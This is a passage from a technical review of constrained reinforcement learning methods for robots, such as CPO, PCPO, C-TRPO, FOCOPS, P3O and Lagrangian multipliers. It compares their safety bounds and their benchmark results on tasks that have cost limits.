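Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs cost whenever it leaves a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs cost for touching bombs. A point mass and a four-legged ant robot did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. The researchers trained each method with five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

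The comparison method, primal-dual optimisation, used the same trust region and line search, and also stepped along H⁻¹(g − λb). But it learned λ gradually, adding 0.01 times the excess cost after each update and keeping λ at or above zero. The comparison therefore changes the safety mechanism and keeps the base algorithm, which is the opposite of what a matched pair does.

CPO brought the cost close to the limit on all five combinations and kept it there, generally without losing return. Training with the learned multiplier usually ended at a safe policy, but the cost often over- or undershot the limit on the way. On Ant-Circle, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run. The λ needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the learned λ, and the cost spiked. In the invented example, CPO sets λ to 1.4 immediately at a cost of 35, while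 a multiplier that starts from zero would need 14 updates at that cost to reach the same value. Starting λ at 1,000 on the point-mass tasks kept the cost down but could greatly reduce the return.

This is good evidence that recomputing λ helped under a trust-region update. It is weaker evidence that CPO met the original cost limits, because on four of the five combinations the plotted cost included an extra term, which Achiam and colleagues call cost shaping. The term is the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a small network that they retrained at every update. It makes the constraint stricter and gives the algorithm a signal before the robot reaches a hazard. In a separate comparison on the true cost, shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, while CPO without it slightly exceeded the limit.

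CPO also needed tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to reduce the weight of distant rewards and costs in the cost-advantage estimates. Otherwise the estimates greatly overstated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. The theorem assumes exact advantages, so it doesn't account for such errors. Ray and colleagues later got poor results from CPO on Safety Gym, and approximation error is a likely cause.

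### Projecting the step and reshaping the trust region

Projection-based CPO (PCPO, 2020) takes a full TRPO step for reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit. In the invented example with a current cost of 24, the TRPO step raises the cost to 32.5, and the projection lowers it to 25. The predicted gain in return is 9.7, compared with 11.9 for CPO, which accounts for the limit from the start.

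PCPO doesn't need a separate recovery step, because it can always project under the linear approximation. However, the projection may leave the trust region. In the example, a step from a current cost of 45 ends at a KL divergence of 0.026, more than twice δ, so CPO's bound no longer applies with the original δ. If the current policy is safe and PCPO measures distance by KL divergence, the projection can't leave the trust region in the quadratic approximation, because it brings the step closer to the current policy.

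This design looks easier than CPO to adapt to a new base algorithm. PPO could supply the reward step, and the projection would need only the cost gradient if it measured distance in parameters. The guarantee would still require the reward step to stay within the trust region.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, alter the trust region itself. In CPO, the cost limit has no effect until a step would cross it, so the policy heads straight for the limit and noisy estimates then carry it over. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the KL divergence that grows as the predicted cost uses up the remaining margin. In the logarithmic version, the condition on an update is

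mean KL divergence + (−u − ln(1 − u)) ≤ δ,

where u is the predicted rise in cost divided by the margin d − J_C(π), and the barrier has a weight of 1. With δ = 0.01, u can't exceed about 0.135. A robot with a cost of 15 and a limit of 25 may therefore plan to add at most 1.35 per update, and at a cost of 24 at most 0.135. The permitted steps shrink as the limit approaches, and the policy tends to move along it. Milosevic and colleagues used a different barrier function in their experiments, one based on x log x, because it performed better.

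An exact version of C-TRPO started from a safe policy would never break the limit. The practical version can overshoot because it estimates the candidate policy's cost with the same surrogate as CPO. When it does, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the cost is below 80% of the limit. Its bound on violations has the same form as CPO's, except that δ shrinks by the amount the barrier uses up. The published formula has one less factor of 1 − γ in the denominator, but only because the paper scales all returns by 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, the bound allows a violation of up to 14 on a scale where cost can't exceed 1, which is proportionally no tighter than CPO's.

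Milosevic and colleagues compared the three methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds, ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. In the first four tasks below, the robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Cost regret is the total excess over the cost limit across all updates, so lower is better.

| Task | Return: CPO | Return: PCPO | Return: C-TRPO | Regret: CPO | Regret: PCPO | Regret: C-TRPO |
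|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 1,710 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 251 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 | 1,228 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 81 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 4,632 | 5,513 | 117 | 56 | 186 |
| Hopper | 1,696 | 1,285 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,423 | 1,056 |
| Point Goal | 20.4 | 18.8 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,674 | 2,460 |
| Point Push | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,626 |
| Car Button | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 7,334 | 6,300 |
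| Racecar Circle | 29.8 | 6.9 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,466 |

PCPO has lower regret on the running tasks, but also much lower returns. C-TRPO matches CPO's returns and cuts regret by 70% to 91% on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. But on Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button, its regret is within 4% of CPO's, and it finishes above the cost limit on all three, with a cost of 36.8 on Car Button. I think the barrier helps most where cost depends smoothly on speed, and much less where the robot has to steer around scattered hazards, so these results don't show that it improves safety in general.

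The recovery rule explains only part of the improvement. When Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same 80% rule, its regret fell but stayed above that of C-TRPO without the rule.

C-TRPO's theoretical argument transfers to other base algorithms more easily than its algorithm does. Milosevic and colleagues note that CPO's bound still holds if the trust region uses any divergence at least as large as the mean KL divergence, so a different base algorithm would keep the bound if it enforced a limit on such a divergence. But C-TRPO adjusts its steps using the curvature matrix H, to which the barrier adds a term in the direction of the cost gradient, and PPO has no such matrix. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) adapted the idea to PPO by replacing the barrier with a penalty in the loss and leaving the KL limit to PPO's own approximation. The resulting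 method uses a related mechanism but lacks C-TRPO's guarantee.

### A cost limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) considers tasks in which any cost means failure, so d = 0. CPO then spends much of its training in recovery, where it ignores reward. The paper proves that CPO can get stuck this way, using a small example with a rewarding state in which one action is safe and another is dangerous. A policy that hasn't yet learned to avoid the dangerous action lowers its cost fastest by staying away from the state. CPO never raises the probability of visiting it, so it never finds the policy that visits the state and acts safely.

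At each update, SB-TRPO computes the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fraction β of it (0.75 in the main experiments). The rest of the permitted policy change can be used to increase reward. With β = 1, the idealised update becomes the CPO update.

In practice, SB-TRPO computes one TRPO step for reward and one for lowering cost, then mixes them, giving the second just enough weight to reach the required cost reduction. Both steps satisfy the quadratic KL limit, so every mixture does too. A line search then checks the KL divergence and rejects any step that raises the cost surrogate. Mixing is simple but can give up more return than necessary. With the gradients of the invented example and a limit of zero, the recovery step lowers return by 8.5 and the mixture lowers it by 5.0, while the exact solution to the same relaxed problem would raise it by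 1.1. Wagner and colleagues avoid the exact solution because they consider it numerically fragile.

They trained on seven tasks for 20 million steps with five seeds, using the version of each navigation task with the most hazards. Each entry gives the final return and cost. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag are TRPO and PPO with a learned multiplier added.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lag | PPO-Lag |
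|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 12 / 4.4 | 0.56 / 3.9 | 13 / 18 | 8.7 / 22 |
| Point Push | 0.43 / 8.0 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 | −1.7 / 7.8 | −0.65 / 9.3 | −0.47 / 27 |
| Car Push | 0.53 / 14 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.58 / 17 | −1.3 / 8.9 | −0.21 / 6.3 | −0.20 / 34 |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 | −2.5 / 8.7 | 0.11 / 17 | 2.8 / 42 |
| Car Goal | 2.1 / 18 | −0.89 / 13 | −0.95 / 17 | −2.1 / 8.5 | 0.29 / 16 | 2.6 / 54 |
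| Hopper | 860 / 0.00 | 880 / 0.00 | 750 / 3.9 | 4.2 / 0.00 | 160 / 2.1 | 890 / 2.9 |
| Swimmer | 49 / 0.87 | −3.8 / 0.02 | −8.2 / 73 | −18 / 0.06 | 21 / 6.3 | 40 / 6.5 |

SB-TRPO is the only method in the table with a positive return on every task, but it is far from meeting a cost limit of zero on the harder ones. On Point Goal and Car Goal, about a third of its episodes included a violation. CPO was safer on these two tasks, with 82% to 86% of episodes completed without a violation, but its return was negative. Raising β makes SB-TRPO safer and lowers its reward, and the trade-off is nearly linear for β between 0.6 and 0.9.

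The comparison puts C-TRPO at a disadvantage because its barrier needs a positive margin below the limit, and no policy has one when the limit is zero. The method can then do little except recover. Measurements on Car Circle are consistent with this. The updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, whereas those of SB-TRPO were mostly at 60° to 70° to it. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for the older methods to 15, they became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward, and gained modest reward on the harder ones.

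TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag apply the same Lagrangian mechanism to different base algorithms. At a cost limit of zero, the TRPO version was more cautious, with a lower average cost on all seven tasks and a lower return on all except Car Circle. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but on Car Goal the average cost was 16 for TRPO-Lag and 54 for PPO-Lag.

Wagner and colleagues prove that their idealised update converges to the lowest achievable cost and, for β below 1, to the best reward at that cost. The proof requires a finite problem and exact costs. It uses the trust region mainly to ensure that each update can reach all sufficiently close policies, so other regions with that property should also work. Their theorem for the practical version covers only sufficiently small steps, and a similar argument works for ordinary gradients without the Fisher matrix.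 A first-order version of SB-TRPO therefore seems feasible, but it would need its own check on step size, because mixing two PPO updates does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one.

### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

The best policy in the earlier two-route example met its limit of 25 on average cost, but exceeded 25 in 30% of episodes. Tangri and Calliess instead limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d to a small ε, such as 2%. A direct approach would run CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode that exceeds d and 0 for the rest. But at a violation rate of 2%, more than half of all 30-episode batches would contain no violations, and so no signal for the constraint.

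Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation from the mean μ and the standard deviation σ alone. The condition becomes

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

For ε = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. An agent with a mean cost of 11 and a standard deviation of 2 just meets a limit of 25. Every episode with some cost contributes to the estimates of the mean and standard deviation, which makes them much less noisy than a count of rare violations.

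Cantelli's condition is conservative because the inequality has to hold for every distribution of costs. In the two-route example, a 2% rule would allow the straight route in 2% of episodes, but the condition allows it in only about 0.18%.

CPO can constrain only quantities that add up step by step, which variance does not do. Canary therefore adds the cost so far, y, to what the agent observes. Without discounting, a step with cost c increases the square of the running total by c² + 2yc. For example, three hazard steps that each cost 1 increase it by 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3². Canary treats this increase as a second cost, uses it to obtain the variance, and applies CPO's surrogates to both costs. If no feasible update exists, Canary first lowers the average cost to the limit if it is too high, then works towards meeting the Cantelli condition.

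Tangri and Calliess tested it with ε = 0.02 and 30 seeds on an ant with a limited battery, a robot avoiding hazards and a small icy grid. The entries below give the violation rate and return, both averaged over the second half of training. CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit the average cost of the worst episodes. CVaR-CPO does this with a trust region, and CPPO with a multiplier on PPO.

| Task | Canary | CPO on violations | CVaR-CPO | CPPO |
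|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% / 81 | 3.0% / 203 | 3.8% / 123 | 4.8% / 48 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% / 4.0 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 4.5% / 7.3 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% / 0.67 | 4.1% / 0.96 | 2.0% / 0.93 | 35.4% / 1.0 |

Canary stayed within 2% in 82 of its 90 runs but had a lower return than CPO on every task. CVaR-CPO had fewer violations than CPPO throughout, but the two differ in safety mechanism as well as base algorithm, so this isn't evidence for trust regions.

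A version of CPO's bound applies to Canary, with the same factor of √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)². The experiments set the discount factor for cost to 1, which makes that factor infinite, so the theorem does not explain the low violation rates. Cantelli's inequality holds for any policy, however the agent learned it. A multiplier on PPO could therefore enforce the same condition from the same batch statistics, without a trust region. It would lose the bound on each update, and also Canary's rule for choosing a recovery step, because that rule depends on how far the cost can fall within the trust region.

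## Constrained methods with first-order updates

CPO needs the Fisher matrix to compute its step, and Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in that step: the limited sample, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate conjugate gradient solution. They and several later groups kept CPO's constrained problem but trained the network with ordinary gradients, as PPO does. This avoids the last two sources of error, but it also removes the calculation that kept each step inside the trust region, so CPO's bound on cost may no longer apply to the trained policy.

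### Fitting the network to an ideal policy

FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, starts by ignoring the network. If the policy could be any table of action probabilities and the current policy meets the cost limit, CPO's problem has an exact solution:

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (A_R(s,a) − λA_C(s,a)) / κ ).

As in CPO, λ is the penalty weight on cost and κ is the penalty weight on KL divergence. Suppose the robot at the edge of a hazard drives straight or turns left with probability 0.5 each. Driving straight has a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 1, while turning left has a reward advantage of −0.6 and a cost advantage of −1. With κ = 1.5, under π*, the robot drives straight with probability 0.69 at λ = 0, 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.13 at λ = 2.

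CPO's bound applies to π* because π* satisfies both the cost condition and the KL condition exactly. FOCOPS then fits the network to π* by minimising the KL divergence between them. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the network, this loss equals

mean KL divergence from π − (1/κ) · E[ρ(A_R − λA_C)],

so the algorithm never has to compute π* itself. The loss is TRPO's surrogate for reward minus priced cost, with a penalty on the KL divergence instead of a limit.

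The trained policy no longer meets the theorem's assumptions once FOCOPS chooses the two Lagrange multipliers, κ and λ. Computing their exact values requires a sum or integral over all actions, which is impractical in large problems. FOCOPS therefore sets κ to a tuned constant and learns λ, raising it after each batch in proportion to the measured excess cost. The derivation of this rule treats the predicted change in cost under π* as zero. CPO penalizes cost as soon as a step would exceed the limit, whereas FOCOPS raises λ only after the measured cost has exceeded it. If the multipliers are wrong, π* may not satisfy either of CPO's conditions, and the network only approximates π*. FOCOPS stops its gradient steps once the mean KL divergence exceeds δ, but it never checks the predicted cost.

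Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, use PCPO's order of steps. Their method, CUP, first improves the reward surrogate with a penalty on the KL divergence. It then looks for the nearest policy that satisfies

J_C(π) + predicted change in cost + β · √(mean KL divergence) ≤ d.

The third term is a safety margin that grows with the distance from the current policy.

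CUP's theorem covers policies that solve both steps exactly. It extends CPO's analysis to generalised advantage estimation, a common way of averaging advantage estimates computed over different numbers of steps, but this makes the bound depend on the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and the usual averaging parameter of 0.95, the constant exceeds CPO's once there are more than about 21 states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the bound places no limit on its cost.

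Also, in the published theorem, the possible violation grows with β and vanishes at β = 0. This looks like a mistake, because setting β = 0 removes the safety margin and leaves PCPO's constraint, which allows violations. Substituting the projection constraint into Yang and colleagues' own cost bound gives a possible violation that shrinks as β grows.

In practice, CUP replaces the exact projection with gradient steps on the distance to the improved policy plus λ times the cost surrogate. Like FOCOPS, it learns λ from how far the measured cost exceeds the limit. Both methods are derived from a constrained problem with a bound, but the resulting algorithms are close to an ordinary learned multiplier with a KL penalty.

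### Putting the limit into PPO's loss

P3O, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds one term to PPO's clipped loss. It minimises

−(clipped reward surrogate) + w · max(0, V),

where V = E[max(ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_C)] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π) − d).

V is the predicted excess over the limit, multiplied by 1 − γ. When V is negative, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as PPO's.

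An invented example uses γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 on discounted cost and the weight w = 20 from the experiments. At the start of an update all ratios are 1 and the cost advantages average zero, so V depends only on the measured cost. Later gradient steps raise or lower the expectation in V, here by 0.008, which corresponds to a change of 0.8 in cost.

| Measured cost | Point in the update | Predicted cost | V | Penalty | What the gradient does |
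|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | start | 24.5 | −0.005 | 0 | raises reward only |
| 24.5 | later | 25.3 | +0.003 | 0.06 | raises reward, lowers cost with weight 20 |
| 25.5 | start | 25.5 | +0.005 | 0.10 | raises reward, lowers cost with weight 20 |
| 25.5 | later | 24.7 | −0.003 | 0 | raises reward only |

The penalty can thus switch on in the middle of an update, before the robot has exceeded the limit, which FOCOPS's multiplier can't do. The penalty is small near the limit, but its gradient jumps from zero to full strength. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, the weight CPO gave to cost was 0.54 at a cost of 24 and 1.4 at 35. With a penalty weight of 20, a step as long as CPO's would lower the return by 8.0, almost as much as a pure recovery step, which lowers it by 8.5.

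Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if w is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. A finite weight is enough because the penalty, unlike a squared one, has a kink at the limit. This theorem uses the states that the new policy would visit, which are unknown. A second theorem bounds the error from using the old policy's states instead, and this error grows with w and with the square root of the KL divergence. The weight must therefore be large enough to make the two problems equivalent but small enough to limit this error. Neither theorem bounds the new policy's cost.

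P3O then replaces the trust region with clipping, which doesn't limit the KL divergence as the second theorem requires, although the implementation stops early when the divergence passes 0.01. The first proof assumes that the constrained solution also minimises the Lagrangian, which is the reward loss plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers. That holds for convex problems but not generally for neural networks.

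P3O can rescale the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that the same w can be used across tasks. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a humanoid this way, with a separate weight for each cost. Its formula also shifts and rescales the limit, so the penalty still starts at the same cost, but the effective weight on cost depends on how much the cost advantages vary in each batch.

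Milosevic and colleagues generalise the P3O loss in C3PO, their PPO version of C-TRPO. The penalty starts before the policy reaches the limit, and this starting point moves towards the limit as the policy gets closer, so the policy can eventually use the whole budget.

The earlier *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) maximises PPO's clipped objective plus a barrier term, log(d − J_C)/t, for each constraint. This term falls to minus infinity as the cost J_C approaches the limit d. Its gradient penalises cost with weight 1/(t(d − J_C)). With t = 20 and a limit of 25, the weight is 0.05 at a cost of 24 and reaches 0.5 only at 24.9. Because the weight rises so late, IPO needs a very accurate cost estimate, but in the two-route example the average of 30 episodes was typically off by about 4. The logarithm is undefined above the limit, so IPO also needs a safe initial policy or a separate way to recover.

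IPO's theorem is that, with m constraints, the optimum of the barrier problem is within m/t of the constrained optimum in the clipped objective. The theorem concerns reward, and its proof treats a point with zero gradient as a minimum, which again requires convexity. Liu and colleagues note that other policy optimisation algorithms could replace PPO, but their theorem doesn't show that the barrier would keep costs down with any of them.

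### What to do above the limit

CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, takes a step that raises reward if the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step that lowers cost otherwise. It uses no multiplier or penalty. With the gradients of the two-parameter example, a policy's cost would go from 24 to 32.5, then to about 18, then to about 27. Smaller steps reduce these swings.

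CRPO is easy to move to a new base algorithm because any algorithm that can maximise a reward can supply both kinds of step. Its theorem is harder to transfer because it assumes natural-gradient steps, and PPO's clipped steps are not natural-gradient steps. Under that assumption, in finite problems, the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, but the theorem doesn't bound the cost of each individual policy.

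*CSPO* starts from PPO with a learned multiplier and adds a correction that is active only above the limit. The correction depends on how steeply the predicted cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the excess is 10 and the cost gradient has length 100, the shortest way back to the limit is a parameter change of 0.1. If the gradient has length 200, half that distance is enough. A method that ignores the slope may overshoot in the second case or recover slowly in the first. CSPO therefore uses the price

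λ + α · (predicted excess) / (length of the cost gradient)²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove.

The correction leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged, because it is zero for every safe policy. A second result is that a sufficiently small gradient step lowers the predicted excess whenever the excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. This guarantees improvement but does not bound how unsafe the next policy can be. The result assumes a smooth cost surrogate and exact gradients, but the trained version uses clipped surrogates, which have kinks, and a noisy gradient length, which it has to cap and average over updates. The experiments build CSPO only on PPO, so they provide no evidence about whether the correction would help another algorithm.

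### Comparisons with CPO and PPO-Lag

Zhang, Vuong and Ross trained FOCOPS on six running tasks with speed limits and two Circle tasks, with ten seeds each. FOCOPS had a higher return than CPO and PPO-Lag on all eight, and exceeded the cost limit by at most about 3%. Yang and colleagues later repeated four of the running tasks with nearly identical limits and again ten seeds. The table gives the return and cost from both studies.

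| Task and limit | Study | CPO | PPO-Lag | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | FOCOPS | 1,406 / 100 | 1,291 / 99 | 1,830 / 103 | – |
| Ant, 103 | CUP | 1,030 / 121 | 1,012 / 112 | 1,663 / 101 | 1,744 / 99 |
| Hopper, 83 | FOCOPS | 1,167 / 80 | 1,434 / 81 | 1,953 / 82 | – |
| Hopper, 83 | CUP | 876 / 77 | 1,010 / 83 | 1,688 / 102 | 2,026 / 80 |
| Humanoid, 20 | FOCOPS | 3,953 / 15.8 | 471 / 18.9 | 4,530 / 18.6 | – |
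| Humanoid, 20 | CUP | 327 / 26.1 | 322 / 22.9 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | FOCOPS | 20 / 23.9 | 30 / 24.7 | 32 / 25.3 | – |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | CUP | 19 / 42.1 | 36 / 54.9 | 28 / 26.5 | 33 / 23.3 |

CUP stayed within the limit on all four tasks and on Humanoid-Circle, where it had the highest return. But CPO's return on Humanoid is twelve times higher in one study than in the other, and FOCOPS's is eight times higher. The difference in limits is far too small to explain this, so the code, tuning or length of training must matter greatly. The order of the methods within each study is more informative than the scores, though it may be biased because each group had more reason to tune its own method.

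The P3O experiments show a similar discrepancy. On Ant-Circle, with a limit of 50 and ten million steps in both studies, FOCOPS earned 966 in its own paper and 232 in P3O's. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used five seeds and obtained these returns and costs:

| Task and limit | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lag | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle, 50 | 254 / 46.2 | 214 / 57.7 | 190 / 27.7 | 232 / 34.5 |
| Point-Gather, 0.5 | 4.57 / 0.51 | 3.11 / 0.73 | 3.49 / 0.48 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

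On Ant-Circle, P3O incurred most of the cost that the limit allowed, while PPO-Lag incurred only slightly more than half. This difference accounts for at least part of P3O's higher return. P3O also met both limits in a navigation task that limited hazards and pillars separately.

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO on three robot tasks, with ten seeds. IPO reached a higher return and a lower cost, although CPO learned faster. They also compared IPO with PPO using a learned multiplier. After a grid search, the multiplier method did as well as IPO on Point-Gather but varied more during training. With a poor starting value and learning rate for the multiplier, it did worst of all on Point-Circle. Only the comparison with the multiplier method keeps the base algorithm fixed. All the comparisons with CPO change both the safety mechanism and the kind of update, so we can't conclude from them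 that first-order updates are better in themselves.

The CSPO experiments retested most of these methods on nine tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine. IPO exceeded it on eight, with costs up to 34.7, which suggests that IPO's barrier doesn't hold under noisy estimates. On Point Goal, the return and cost were 23.8 and 23.7 for CSPO, 21.8 and 22.0 for PPO-Lag, 22.6 and 26.9 for CPO, and 15.6 and 30.8 for FOCOPS. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS stayed within the cost limit and had a return of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

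The methods differed more during training. After exceeding the limit on Point Goal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs (of 20,000 steps each) to get back under it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag, 9.3 for CUP and 21.5 for FOCOPS. CSPO also recovered faster than PPO-Lag on the other eight tasks. CSPO without its correction is PPO-Lag, so this is good evidence that the correction speeds recovery, although CSPO's α was set separately for running and navigation tasks. The slow recovery of FOCOPS and CUP is harder to interpret because their multipliers had a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.035 for PPO-Lag.

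### What remains of CPO's bound

P3O keeps the form of CPO's cost constraint, but clipping makes it stricter. The clipped cost surrogate takes the larger of two values for each sample, so it is never lower than the unclipped one. If training lowers the probability of a costly action from 0.40 to 0.20, the clipped surrogate is calculated as if the probability had fallen only to 0.32. A policy with V ≤ 0 at the end of a P3O update therefore meets CPO's cost condition on that batch.

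The bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, because it also requires a limit on KL divergence, which neither clipping nor early stopping guarantees. P3O also doesn't guarantee that V is negative when its gradient steps end. FOCOPS and CUP have a bound for their ideal updates, but they don't check that the trained network satisfies the bound's conditions.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross call it an open question whether PPO-Lag has any worst-case guarantee. Any of these methods could regain CPO's bound by saving the policy after each pass over the batch and keeping the last version that meets both of CPO's conditions, if there is one.

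Losing the bound may matter little in practice, because it is too loose to explain why a policy stays near a cost of 25. In the CSPO experiments, CPO finished above the cost limit on Hopper, Car Button, Car Goal and Point Goal despite its theorem.

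## Lagrange multipliers on top of PPO and TRPO

FOCOPS and CUP are close to the ordinary Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight λ on cost during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, credit Ray and colleagues with the first versions of this method for PPO, TRPO and SAC. Turning TRPO or PPO into its Lagrangian version takes only two extra steps, according to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe algorithms. The method's theory gives more support than CPO's for changing the base algorithm freely, but its assumptions hold only roughly in real training.

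### From a constraint to a price

The Lagrangian combines return and cost in one number:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The constrained problem can be written as max over π of min over λ of L, as if an opponent saw the policy and then picked λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the return. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ indefinitely. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

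Reversing the order gives an easier problem. Let D(λ) be the largest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. Finding it is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. D(λ) is never below the best safe return, because a safe policy's L is at least its return. Each policy's L is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_C(π), so D, the highest of these lines at each point, is convex. Gradient descent on D gives the multiplier update

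λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is the learning rate of the multiplier. The update needs only a measurement of the current cost.

In the two-route example, always driving straight gives L = 20 − 35λ and always taking the detour gives L = 10 + 15λ. The larger of the two values is smallest at λ = 0.2, where both equal 13, which is also the return of the best safe policy.

### Why any base algorithm might do

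In general, the smallest value of D can be higher than the best safe return, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

Return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so the proof instead describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies belongs to some third policy. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and zero gap follows from a standard theorem. This result requires policies that can choose at random. If the robot had to pick one route for good, its best safe return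 would be 10, while the minimum of D would still be 13.

For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap shrinks as the network's largest error in approximating an arbitrary policy shrinks. They concede that most policy networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network can't represent a policy that makes a robot swerve left or right with equal probability but never drive straight. PPO and TRPO usually train the same kind of network, so this limitation doesn't favour either.

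The result doesn't always hold when the cost limit must be met under the worst of several possible models of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of this with a positive duality gap. Paternain and colleagues also note that their theorems don't cover problems with TRPO's divergence constraint, although they expect the result could be adapted.

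### What the base algorithm has to deliver

Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every multiplier λ, the base algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian L is within some error e of the best. Their procedure then brings the dual function D close to the constrained optimum, with a gap of at most e plus the network's approximation error and a term that grows with the step size η. Changing the base algorithm changes e, but nobody can measure e on a realistic robot task because the best policy is unknown.

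A small e also doesn't guarantee a safe policy. At λ = 0.2, always driving straight exactly maximises L, so e = 0, but its cost is 60. At λ = 0.3, the detour scores 14.5 and the straight route 9.5, so an algorithm with an error of 5 might still choose the straight route.

Paternain and colleagues tested the procedure on a grid where the shortest path to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge. When they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step per λ, the gap closed more slowly and only approximately, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

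Practical algorithms update the policy and λ together instead of training the policy to convergence for every λ, and the proofs require the policy to learn much faster than λ. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) requires both learning rates to fall during training and the ratio of λ's rate to the policy's to approach zero. For example, the rates at update k could be 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.75 for the policy. Common implementations keep λ's rate fixed, so they don't satisfy this condition. The proof also assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the cost used in training meets the limit. Otherwise, training could get stuck at an unsafe policy however high λ rose.

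RCPO trains its critic on the discounted sum of r − λc but updates λ from the measured value of the original constraint. In its main experiments, six simulated robots had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. RCPO on PPO finished at 15.2% to 26.7%, slightly above the limit on three robots. A fixed penalty of 0.1 gave the ant 16.6% torque and a reward of 1,012, but left the swimmer at 32.8% and stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward. These results support learning λ, but they don't test the choice of base algorithm, because RCPO's other experiment, a grid world, changed both the algorithm (to A2C) and the task.

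The theory in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also assumes an unbiased estimate of the current policy's cost. Fresh batches of complete episodes provide one, but implementations don't always use them. In the PPO experiments in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), each batch covered 128 steps from each of 104 simulated robots, while an episode lasted 1,000 steps. The cost of a finished episode therefore reflected about eight successive policies, and λ was updated using partly outdated information.

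### Safe on average, unsafe at any one time

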